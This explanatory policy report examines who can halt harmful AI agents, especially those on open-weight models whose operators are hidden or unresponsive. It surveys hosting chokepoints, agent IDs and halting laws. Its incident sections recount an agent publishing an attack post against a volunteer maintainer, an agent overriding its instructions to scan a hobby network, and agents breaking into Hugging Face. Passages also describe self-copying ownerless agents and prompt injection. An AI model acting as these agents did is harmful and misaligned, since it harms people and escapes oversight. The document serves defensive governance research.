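# Halting harmful AI agents that run on open-weight models with no reachable operator

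## How an AI agent runs and who can normally stop it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and a program carries them out with limited human supervision. The person or organisation that runs an agent is its operator. Agents write software, answer mail, browse websites and make payments, but some cause harm by spamming people, overloading other companies' services or breaking into computers. Usually, the operator switches a harmful agent off, or the company that serves the model closes the operator's account. Neither method works if the operator is hidden, silent or hostile and the agent runs on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. Who can still halt such an agent depends on how it is built and whose machines it runs on.

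### The parts of an agent

The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs them, usually on servers with specialised processors. It takes in text and returns text. The agent program is ordinary software that calls the model, holds the credentials (passwords and keys) and carries out the actions. The program and the model often run on different servers, which often belong to different firms. An agent also needs accounts with the services it uses, and money to pay for them.

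One invented example is an agent that sends malicious code to open-source software projects. Many such projects accept changes from strangers once a volunteer maintainer has reviewed them. The agent submits small fixes that look useful, but each contains a hidden function that steals the passwords of anyone who installs the software. It reaches the internet through a network address that its operator rents from a hosting company. The operator pays the bills in stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers try to keep their value matched to an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

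In one submission, the agent program sends the model its instructions, a record of events so far and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns text containing a request to submit a particular change to a project. Nothing has happened outside the two machines yet. The program reads the request, attaches the key for the agent's account on a code-hosting site, and sends the change through the rented address. The site checks the key and publishes the proposed change under the account's name. The program then adds the site's reply to its record and calls the model again.

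*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, builds on the distinction between a model requesting an action and a program carrying it out. Even text in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. Because the program is ordinary software, someone can stop it by ordinary means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. This works whatever the model produces, but only if someone willing to act controls the credential, account or connection.

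The effect of a halt depends on what is halted. If someone kills the example agent's program, the submissions stop, but the operator can start a copy on another machine within minutes. If the model stops responding, the program keeps running without new instructions until it reaches another copy of the model, and requests it has already sent may still go through. Revoking the key at the code-hosting site ends submissions from that one account, but the program and the model can still use a second account or a different site. Shutting down a server stops whatever runs on it and may destroy logs that investigators need. Perez counts six such places to intervene, from the model down to the power supply. A halt at any of them leaves earlier effects in place. For example, malicious code that a maintainer has already accepted stays in the software until somebody removes it.

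### Stopping an agent that uses a closed model

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers reach the model through accounts. Suppose the example agent uses a closed model and a maintainer discovers the hidden function. The maintainer sends the developer a stop request, which is a message asking someone with control over an agent to halt it. The developer searches its records for the session in which the model wrote the function, identifies the account and ends its access, so the program's next call to the model fails.

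The developer also has milder and harsher options. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, says a hosting developer can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. In an extreme case that Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore them until July 1. Every agent that depended on those models lost them at the same time, whoever its operator was.

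The difficult step is linking an agent's observed behaviour to the account behind it, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls agent attribution. The victim sees the harm, the source accounts and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the company serving the model. That company sees the model calls and the account that made them, but not what the agent did with the answers. In the paper's example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, in July 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic that it should contact OpenAI. The two companies found the link when their separate investigations converged. Investigators can fill such gaps with platform records, financial trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues regard the number of cases, each needing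 its own inquiry across several organisations, as the main obstacle.

So stopping an agent the normal way is slower and less certain than the outline suggests, even for closed models. But once the agent's activity is attributed, a single company can issue a warning or slow, suspend or terminate the agent's access without the operator's consent.

### What changes with open weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up that power over every copy that others download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, treats the release as irreversible. Anyone can run the weights on their own computers or in a cloud account, and no mechanism exists for rolling back all copies. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy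 stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Developers of such models say much the same. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, add that the developer cannot observe deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a developer can change filters, cancel access or shut the system down only until the weights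 become publicly available.

The maintainer in the example now gains nothing by complaining to the model's developer. The developer received no requests from the agent, so it has no logs to search and no account to close. It may not even be able to confirm that the agent used its model, since the operator could have retrained the copy or combined it with another model.

Tse and colleagues describe open release as moving the capacity for oversight from the developer to the organisations downstream. They also point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run. An operator who wants to use the strongest models but does not own the necessary hardware must therefore get computing power from a provider, who may be able to withdraw it. Smaller models avoid this dependence but are somewhat less capable. Nobody has a full record of who runs which models,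 because decentralised distribution makes their spread hard to track.

### Four hosting arrangements

The example agent could run in four ways, with the same model, the same code and the same victims in each.

In the provider-served arrangement, the operator runs the agent program and an inference provider runs the open-weight model. An inference provider is a company that runs models on its own machines and answers requests for paying accounts. This arrangement resembles the closed-model case, and Chocron and colleagues include it in their tracing method, naming OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples of such providers. They consider access through a company's interface the default for capable agents, whether the operator is honest or malicious, because it saves the operator the cost and labour of running the model. Unlike with a closed model, however, an operator who loses an account at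 one inference provider can often buy access to the same model from another, and no developer can withdraw the model from all of them.

An operator can rent servers from a cloud or compute provider and run the model on them. The provider has the customer's account and payment records and can switch the servers off. It usually doesn't receive the model calls as separate, readable requests, so it has much less to search when someone complains.

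In an own-hardware arrangement, the operator possesses the machines that run both the model and the agent program. No company supplies the computing, so nobody outside can cut it off by closing an account. The agent still needs electricity, an internet connection and the services it acts on.

In the hijacked-machine arrangement, an agent uses computers or model servers without their owners' consent. The example agent might send its model calls to a server that a university department left open to the internet. The department has every right to stop this and would probably do so as soon as it noticed the calls.

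The table shows how the options differ for the example agent. A chokepoint is a service that an agent depends on and whose provider can cut the agent off without the operator's cooperation.

| Hosting arrangement | Who can cut off the model | Who can halt the agent program | What lapses if the stablecoin payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-served | The inference provider | The operator, or the host if the program runs on a rented machine | Model access and the rented address |
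| Rented-server | The cloud or compute provider | The same provider, if the program runs there too | The machines and the rented address |
| Own-hardware | The operator | The operator | The rented address |
| Hijacked-machine | The owner of the machine or model server | The owner of the machine on which the program runs | The rented address, if the agent still uses one |

In all four arrangements, the code-hosting site can close the agent's account, and the hosting company can take back the rented address. These measures interrupt the attack on software projects, but the model and the program still work. If the agent runs on the operator's own hardware, outsiders can do little else unless the authorities seize the machine or someone cuts its power or internet connection.

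### How an operator can be missing

An anonymous operator may be willing to stop their agent. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. The affected company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose agent is sending it. It may not need the operator's name, because a host or inference provider that can match the traffic to a customer can forward the stop request without revealing the customer's identity.

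Further tracing does not help when the operator is known but does not answer. The mailbox may be abandoned, the company may have been dissolved, or the owner may be on a long flight. The remedy is a second party with the power to act after a reasonable time, preferably by a pause that the operator can later undo, because the same account may also run harmless work.

Asking a malicious operator to stop an agent can do damage, because it alerts the operator, who can then move the agent, open new accounts and delete evidence. In such cases, providers do better to act without notice and at several chokepoints at once, and to preserve their records for the police. In Chocron and colleagues' design, the company that searches its logs keeps the search confidential from the operator. The paper also separates benign from malicious operators, because a method that works for careless operators can fail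 if a malicious one filters or rewrites what the agent reads to defeat tracing.

Operators can be both anonymous and malicious, and the victim seldom knows at the start which kind of operator is involved. The hidden function in the example could come from a criminal, or from an honest company's agent that was hijacked by an instruction planted on a web page (prompt injection). The maintainer's first step has to be tolerable in either case. Suspending the agent's account at the code-hosting site is one such step, because it does little harm to an honest company and at least delays a criminal.

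An agent may also have no operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a type of agent that obtains its own funds, pays for its own operation and can move or copy itself between machines without continuing human participation. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a similar agent that keeps trading from its own wallet after its owner dies or loses the keys, or after the online collective that owns it falls apart. The paper is speculative design and includes an invented technical standard dated 2035, but it draws on an existing system, Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Spore.fun runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep and create successors. It uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter, though the owner can still switch the machine off.

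Such agents remain rare, and the best-known incident of 2026 did not involve one. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that the OpenAI agents in the July intrusion earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power, and that OpenAI began shutting down the runs once its monitoring flagged them. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that break-ins and break-outs by AI agents have happened but that a full escape is still hypothetical.

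Stop requests, fines and prosecutions all need a person to target. Without one, the remaining parties who could intervene are those that supply the agent's money, machines and connections. Hu and Fangting expect ownerless agents to be controlled this way, with stablecoin issuers freezing funds and online services refusing access. They compare this to quarantine, and the comparison fits because an agent on a blockchain that cannot pay for its next transaction is only suspended. Anyone who later sends money to its wallet can restart it.

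## Whom stop proposals and laws expect to answer

In most proposals and laws for stopping AI agents, somebody reports the harm, the report reaches a party that controls the agent, and that party halts it. These documents set out who should act and are not evidence that anyone would, but readers can check whether the drafters planned for a recipient who never replies.

### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each running copy of an AI system carry an ID, a unique string with information attached, such as the name of the company that runs the system, its safety documents and a record of earlier incidents. In the paper's shutdown scenario, an agent that gathers recommendations for its user starts to malfunction, spamming forums and overloading websites. The sites block it and use the ID to notify its deployer, the organisation that runs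 it for users. The deployer sees several complaints about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down. A site acting alone can only revoke the agent's key or block its network address, which doesn't keep it off other sites.

The scenario has no further step if the deployer ignores the complaints. Chan and colleagues list unresponsive deployers as a limitation, and each site can then only block the agent on its own. The problem is worse with a self-hosted agent because the operator is also the deployer. In the running example, the code-hosting site would be notifying the person who wrote the password-stealing function. The paper leaves systems that users run for themselves to future work, so it covers neither the own-hardware nor the rented-server arrangement. Under the provider-served arrangement, an inference provider could issue an ID for its model, but the agent program belongs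 to the operator, who decides whether a submission carries the ID.

If the example agent presents no ID, the code-hosting site is back to closing its accounts one at a time.

A copied ID does more damage than a missing one. If the agent presents an ID that belongs to an honest software company, the complaints go to that company. It finds nothing in its logs or shuts down an agent that did nothing wrong, and the malicious submissions continue. Chan and colleagues describe two safeguards. The issuer can digitally sign each ID to prevent forgery, and can cryptographically bind the ID to the system's outputs so that nobody can attach it to another agent's work. They still advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence, since a false accusation could fall on someone who can't afford to fight it. Neither safeguard stops a holder from lending a genuine ID to somebody else.

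The malicious operator might also obtain their own ID. For self-run systems, the paper suggests an automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a free service that gives websites certificates for encrypted connections. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, but not who the applicant is. An agent ID issued this way would be genuine and correctly signed, but complaints would still go to the malicious operator.

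*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) places IDs among a larger group of tools that includes identity binding, in which somebody verifies the legal identity of a person or company and links it to the agent's actions, much as a vehicle registry links a driver to a number plate. A trusted intermediary can keep the name confidential and release it only when, say, a court needs it. This works well when the operator is anonymous but honest, because the intermediary could forward a complaint. If the operator is malicious, identity binding may give the police a suspect, but it doesn't halt the agent, and a stolen or borrowed identity leads them to the wrong person.

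The same paper proposes agent channels, separate entrances through which agents would use an online service. In an emergency, the service could close the agents' entrance and leave the human one open. The example agent would use the human entrance, and Chan and colleagues accept that such channels may miss many agents.

A rollback voids or reverses an agent's action, as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, and needs no answer from the operator. The maintainers of a software project can remove a malicious change no matter who sent it, although they can't recover passwords it has already stolen.

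The 2025 paper addresses self-hosting more directly than its predecessor. Chan and colleagues write that no intermediary can monitor agents that run locally, so reports from those who deal with such agents would have to fill the gap. The maintainer could report the hidden function. Chan and colleagues list as an open research question which organisations should respond to incidents involving locally run agents. They also note that several civil-society groups collect incident reports, but that no mechanism yet commits a government or company to respond to them. A victim of an anonymous agent may also have little to report that would help an investigator.

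The legal scholar Noam Kolt reaches the same problem through agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. As Perez recounts, Kolt puts termination first among the ways of enforcing rules against AI agents, but warns that it may be costly or that an agent may resist it. He also quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents will accumulate like space junk unless a framework specifies "under what authority to turn them off", but Kolt does not pursue the point. The shutdown scenario in the 2024 paper on IDs, which came from an idea of Zittrain's, covers whom to notify but not who may act when the notice fails.

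### Four elements of a stop

Perez makes authority the centre of his study and divides any stop into four elements:

- *Technical affordances* are the interruptions that are physically possible, including where, how quickly and with what harm to others.
- *Interruption authority* is the power to stop something, with its conditions and the means of contesting it.
- *Epistemic triggers* are the kinds of evidence that justify a stop.
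- *Epistemic standing* determines whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute one.

His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone present can see the danger, is allowed to press the button and needs no expertise to do so. With an agent, the evidence, access and authority are split among different parties. The maintainer who finds the hidden function has the evidence but no access to the machine that runs the agent. If that machine is rented, the cloud company can switch it off, but it hasn't seen the evidence and may hesitate to cut off a paying customer on a stranger's word. A court has the authority to order a halt, but it needs someone to address the order to.

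Anyone who makes agents easier to stop also has to guard against false stop requests. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. He therefore wants each stop command authenticated and its sender's authority checked by means that the agent cannot alter. A cloud company that receives the maintainer's complaint also needs to verify it, since a competitor could forge one to take down an honest business.

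The table below lists Perez's six sites of intervention, how a halt at each site can fall short, and who typically controls the site. The last column applies his scheme to an agent running on its operator's own hardware.

| Site | How a halt there falls short | Typical controller | Controller under own-hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued may still take effect | Model provider | Operator |
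| Interfaces to tools and services | The program may retry, change tools or find another route | Deployer | Operator on one side, each online service on the other |
| The program's server | The program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company | Operator |
| The model's servers | The program keeps running, with requests already issued | Model provider | Operator |
| The processors | Export controls govern who acquires them, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator | Operator, after purchase |
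| The power supply | Logs may be corrupted, and outside effects remain | Utility or data centre | Utility and operator |

Perez acknowledges that the list of sites is incomplete. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Someone could have intervened there too, by closing the store.

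### What forty laws, standards and policies require

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding provisions that empower a public authority to order a halt, require a private party to carry one out, or require systems to be built so that they can be halted. The other 33 either don't deal with halting or do so without legal force. For example, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or withholding a release, but not for halting a model that is already running.

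| Binding instrument | Who must stop, or can order a stop | If that party does not act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Businesses suspend their use of a risky system; national authorities can require its withdrawal or recall | The authority itself restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls the system |
| California AI Transparency Act | A provider revokes the licence of a customer who has disabled the system's disclosure of AI origin | State or local government lawyers can sue |
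| China's generative AI measures (2023) | The provider stops generating and transmitting illegal content | Regulators can order the service suspended |
| China's human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider limits or stops a service on finding a major security threat | Regulators can order the service stopped |
| South Korea's informatization act | Any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown | No dedicated institution takes over |
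| South Korea's AI act | The science minister can order a business to end a breach of its safety duties | The business faces an administrative fine |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | State agencies can require suspension or recall |

Most of these fallbacks are further orders, fines or lawsuits, which need a known recipient just as the original duty did. China's 2023 measures come closest to a plan for a provider out of reach. They direct the national internet regulator to ask other bodies to take technical and other action against services from outside the mainland. But this provision covers foreign services that the state can identify, not an agent of unknown origin.

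Only the EU, Vietnamese and older South Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, revoking a licence or ending a violation. No instrument in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent runs on, and none imposes duties on the websites where people download models. Perez also finds none that provides for a halt in several places at once, although stopping an agent with spare accounts and a second server may require one.

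Perez's survey deliberately excludes laws that regulate older activities that AI has since entered, but general powers can also stop an AI system. For example, Anthropic withdrew two models after the US government issued an export-control order in June 2026. The survey therefore supports a claim about laws written for AI, but leaves open what a prosecutor could do with a search warrant.

Reporting laws do little to help an outsider such as the maintainer. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. According to Perez, neither law specifies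 what the recipient should do next or ensures that it has the power and skill to intervene. Developers also cannot see what downloaded copies of their models do, so they may not know there is an incident to report.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. By early October, the bill had one co-sponsor and had been referred to a subcommittee, but Congress had not enacted it.

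Under the bill, a covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole technology down. It would also have to report serious incidents to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. Once the Secretary determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order any of those measures, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

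The definitions limit this to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system or another that incorporates it, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

A self-hosted copy of an expensive open-weight model could meet the $100 million test, because the test counts development costs, not running costs. The bill would still not cover the operator of the example agent, who offers the model to nobody and earns far less than $500 million from it. Of the four hosting arrangements, the bill clearly covers only the provider-served one, and there only the largest inference providers. A cloud company that only rents out machines is probably not covered either, since Perez reads the emergency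 orders as aimed at whoever operates the technology, not at compute providers.

The Secretary would update both definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their model weights available, so the thresholds could come down. But the bill exempts anyone who uses or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, and the yearly update could not remove that exemption. Even if the definitions were wide enough to include the example operator, the Secretary would have no way to send that operator an order.

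It is unclear what the bill requires of developers who release model weights. A covered company must remain able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity". If that phrase includes copies that strangers have downloaded, no covered company could release the weights of a covered model without losing an ability the bill requires it to keep. If it includes only the company's own service, the bill does not apply to downloaded copies.

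Its definition of an incident also fits malicious operators poorly. One kind of incident is conduct that a "developer or operator" did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. If an operator instructs an agent to steal passwords, the operator intended the theft but the developer did not, and the definition does not specify whose intention matters. The separate power to suspend an account avoids this problem because it covers any violation of law.

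An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its derivatives, though only those under the developer's control. In some circumstances, it would have extended this duty to operators of computing clusters, so it would also have covered some rented servers. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

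The EU AI Act divides its stopping duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. "Deployer" here means roughly what this report calls the operator, not the hosting organisation that Chan and colleagues mean by the term. The main duties concern high-risk systems, a category built around regulated products and sensitive uses such as hiring, education and essential services. A provider must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can halt it safely. If a deployer has reason to think that the system is risky, it has to stop using it for the time being and alert both the national market surveillance authority and the system's provider or distributor.

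Perez objects that the Act has each of these parties notify the next, with deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, but requires nobody to confirm that the system has stopped. The deployer judges whether there is a risk, relying largely on the provider's instructions. No public authority can press the stop button that the Act requires. A member of the public can complain to the market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

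A password-stealing agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. Even if it were, responsibility would lead back to the operator, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes its purpose takes over the provider's duties. An operator who retrains an open-weight model and builds an agent around it could be both provider and deployer, so the deployer's duty to notify the provider would mean notifying themselves. The company that trained the model would owe this new provider information and technical access, but Perez notes that those duties are meant to help get the system approved, not to interrupt it.

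The Act also gives the European Commission power over the general-purpose models on which such systems run. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open-weight model, this can end official distribution and any service the developer runs itself, but copies already downloaded keep working.

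### An emergency power over infrastructure

Perez proposes filling the gap with legislation that would let a supervising agency give orders to the companies whose services an agent relies on. These could include compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry the agent's requests to its tools. The agency could require them to interrupt specified activity when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. It would have to give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming the activity. Orders would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need, and those affected could seek prompt review.

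Of all these schemes, this one depends least on the operator's cooperation, because it would reach an inference provider or a cloud company even if the customer had vanished. In the running example, the agency could order the inference provider to suspend the account behind the malicious submissions without warning the operator. But an order has to identify the activity it stops, so the agency would first have to know which provider and which account were involved, and the proposal doesn't help it find out.

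Perez also wants an interruption plan, written before deployment, that binds every party whose help would be needed to stop the agent. A company that deploys an agent openly can write one, but a criminal who stays hidden won't, so an order to stop the criminal's agent would have to work without it.

Borders also cause trouble because the machines and services behind one agent can belong to firms in several countries. Perez cites the precedent of the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers voluntarily worked together to contain it, and a participant later recalled that nobody could compel the others because they would have quit. A statute could compel firms within one jurisdiction. Under the own-hardware arrangement, the agency would have no compute provider or model host to give orders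 to.

### Refusing agents without identification

Defenders of IDs can reply that a scheme doesn't have to catch every operator. Agents need services to act, and if the important ones turn away agents without valid IDs, a missing operator matters much less. In their scam-call example, Chan and colleagues note that an operator could avoid IDs by running the agents privately, and answer that the telephone company should demand an ID before connecting a call. They point to HTTPS, the standard for encrypted web connections, which spread without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it. This reply is strong because services can refuse agents in all four hosting arrangements, including own-hardware, without anyone having to find the operator first.

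Requiring IDs from agents assumes that a service can tell an agent from a person. The example agent submits its changes through an ordinary account, and many human volunteers on open-source projects use pseudonyms. A site that demands IDs only from declared agents will receive them mainly from honest ones. The puzzles websites use to block automated visitors are unreliable, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2025. Working faster than a human can also reveal an agent, but an agent can avoid this by slowing down.

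An ID also has to be backed by real checks. The 2025 paper describes how the company TrustARC certified websites' privacy practices, often without any checks, and cites evidence that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Website operators with something to hide had good reason to want the certificate. Agent IDs could become similarly unreliable if issuers competed for customers by checking little.

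Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments rather than a general refusal of agents without IDs. These agents would keep their access but may face restrictions, such as a cap on the number of requests. Strict requirements would be reserved for services with large direct effects, such as big financial transactions and contact with human beings. Submitting code to a volunteer project is not among their examples, though a single accepted change can reach everyone who installs the software. A cap on submissions from unidentified accounts would slow the example agent, but it would also limit every newcomer who wanted to contribute without giving a name.

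## What ended real incidents when the operator was missing

In three incidents in 2026, people dealt with troublesome AI agents without knowing who ran them. None is a confirmed open-weight case, and one involved closed models. But the victims, like those of an open-weight agent, had no known operator or model company to complain to. Two of the incidents ended when the operator chose to shut the agent down. In the other, the victim fought off the agents before anyone knew whose they were.

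### An agent that attacked a volunteer

Matplotlib, a Python charting library, requires a human to take part in every new code contribution. In February 2026, a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to the library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognised the submission as the work of an AI agent and closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The reference site Longterm Wiki dates the post to February 11, about 30 to 40 minutes after the rejection.

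In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. He spent hours that day writing a reply, and thinks few other targets would have had the time and knowledge to do so.

Shambaugh had nobody to send a stop request to. He asked readers to help him study the account's public activity, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how. The data showed that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published its attack eight hours in, which Shambaugh takes as good evidence that it was acting on its own. But he could not identify a person from the data. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but he thinks the pattern reflected when American users were active, because the agent was often responding to other people.

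Shambaugh then publicly asked anyone running an agent on OpenClaw, the agent program that MJ Rathbun used, to check whether MJ Rathbun was theirs. The operator could stay anonymous but had to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A prankster without access to those accounts could not post the key. A hosting company could use the same check when a stranger claims to own an agent and asks for its shutdown.

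The agent's own statements didn't help, since it wrote in one comment both that its operator had told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

GitHub was better placed to act than Shambaugh. It hosted the agent's account, code submissions and blog, so a suspension could have interrupted all three. It probably also had the agent's network address, which could have pointed to the company hosting the agent. Yet the agent was still submitting code and blogging the following week. Matplotlib's maintainers could only reject what it sent to their project. A suspension might not have stopped the agent for long, since Longterm Wiki reports that it had suggested resubmitting its code from a different account.

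Some bystanders apparently tried to stop the agent with a phrase that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. According to commenters on Shambaugh's blog, many people posted it on the agent's GitHub pages. This could only work while the agent was using Claude. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his own case, they often broke off, and the commenters blamed the phrase.

The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologised and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. The operator described the agent as a social experiment with very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to answer without asking. Shambaugh's fourth post adds that the operator left the agent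 running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported the end of the case on February 21. A notice on the agent's GitHub profile stated that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator was deleting its virtual machine and virtual private server, a rented share of a hosting company's computer. The public appeal, the press coverage or something the operator never mentioned may have prompted the shutdown. Deleting the machines would have destroyed any evidence on them that the operator had not copied.

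The operator had switched between several models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This doesn't establish whether any of the models was open-weight. One blog commenter guessed that the agent used a Chinese open-weight model but gave no evidence. If one provider had closed the operator's account, the agent would have lost one model and kept the others. The company renting out the private server could have done more if the agent program ran there, but Shambaugh had no way to identify that company.

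MJ Rathbun may not have written the attack unprompted. 404 Media cautioned in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that the information then online could not show whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person posing as one. The operator's later statement is anonymous and hard to check. This uncertainty affects who deserves the blame more than how to stop the activity, because GitHub could suspend the account in either case.

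### A scan that cost its operator $6,531

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone by linking their own small networks through encrypted connections. *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a member's account of what happened when an agent asked to join on May 9, 2026.

The agent introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" and said that its user wanted an index of the network. It asked an administrator to fill in its registration, because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. It also said that its user had given it a key, expiring the following week, for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

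The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. When it answered that it needed its operator's permission to write code, they told it to ask. They knew the operator only by a username, so their message had to go through the agent, which might not pass it on.

In the members' chat, some members suspected that "index" meant a port scan, which probes machines to find out which services they run and can be a first step toward a break-in. One member thought the message might be a scam. DN42's policies allow scanning but ask members to announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the rate of requests reasonable. The members therefore had reason to ask the agent for an opt-out before they tried to get rid of it.

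The agent later submitted its own registration, so either the operator had given permission or the restriction in its instructions had failed. It also set up servers on AWS and built a website with notes on how the members behaved in chat. The members misled it, wasted its outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and tried to trap it in a tarpit, a site that feeds an automated reader endless useless text. Lan Tian reports that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and was left with an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

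Lan Tian's account includes a calculation for scanning the address block fd00::/8. The block fixes the first eight of an address's 128 bits, so it contains 2^120 addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36. At a million addresses a second, a complete scan would take roughly 4 × 10^22 years. An agent that took such a task literally would run until somebody stopped it or its money ran out.

Even if the operator had vanished, the agent could not have ordered more servers from AWS once its key expired, although those already running would normally have kept running and adding to the bill. Amazon could also have suspended the account. DN42's members could keep the agent off the network because a newcomer needs existing members to connect to it. About two months earlier, another agent had registered correctly, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table, so it had never joined.

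Running up an agent's costs is a poor substitute for a stop request. It punishes a careless operator, but if a criminal is using a stolen cloud account, the bill goes to the account's owner. An agent running on the operator's own hardware has no cloud bill. In this incident, the agent's opening message named its cloud provider but not its model, so it is evidence about agents on rented servers but not about open-weight models.

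### An intrusion stopped before anyone knew its source

Hugging Face contained the July 2026 intrusion, involving about 700 of OpenAI's agents, without first finding their operator. Perez recounts that OpenAI credited Hugging Face's security team and the AI agents that the team used.

The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. If containment had depended on asking the right company to stop its agents, they could have kept their access for another week.

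The models were OpenAI's own closed models, but Hugging Face could have used the same defence against any model, run in any of the four hosting arrangements, because it controlled the computers under attack and could cut off access to them.

This kind of defence protects only the target that uses it, and it takes skills that a volunteer like Shambaugh may not have. Securing his own website would not have kept the attack post off the agent's blog. The later identification also depended on OpenAI having run the agents itself, which a developer does not do when a stranger has downloaded the weights.

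### What stopped 241 of 1,213 recorded systems

Perez looked for a wider pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and applied the questions to the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

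Perez had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classify every incident without seeing the other's answers. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, then what had stopped the system, if anything, and then whether a stop had been feasible. Where they disagreed, Perez applied rules he had fixed in advance, though he completed those rules after seeing the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. He personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

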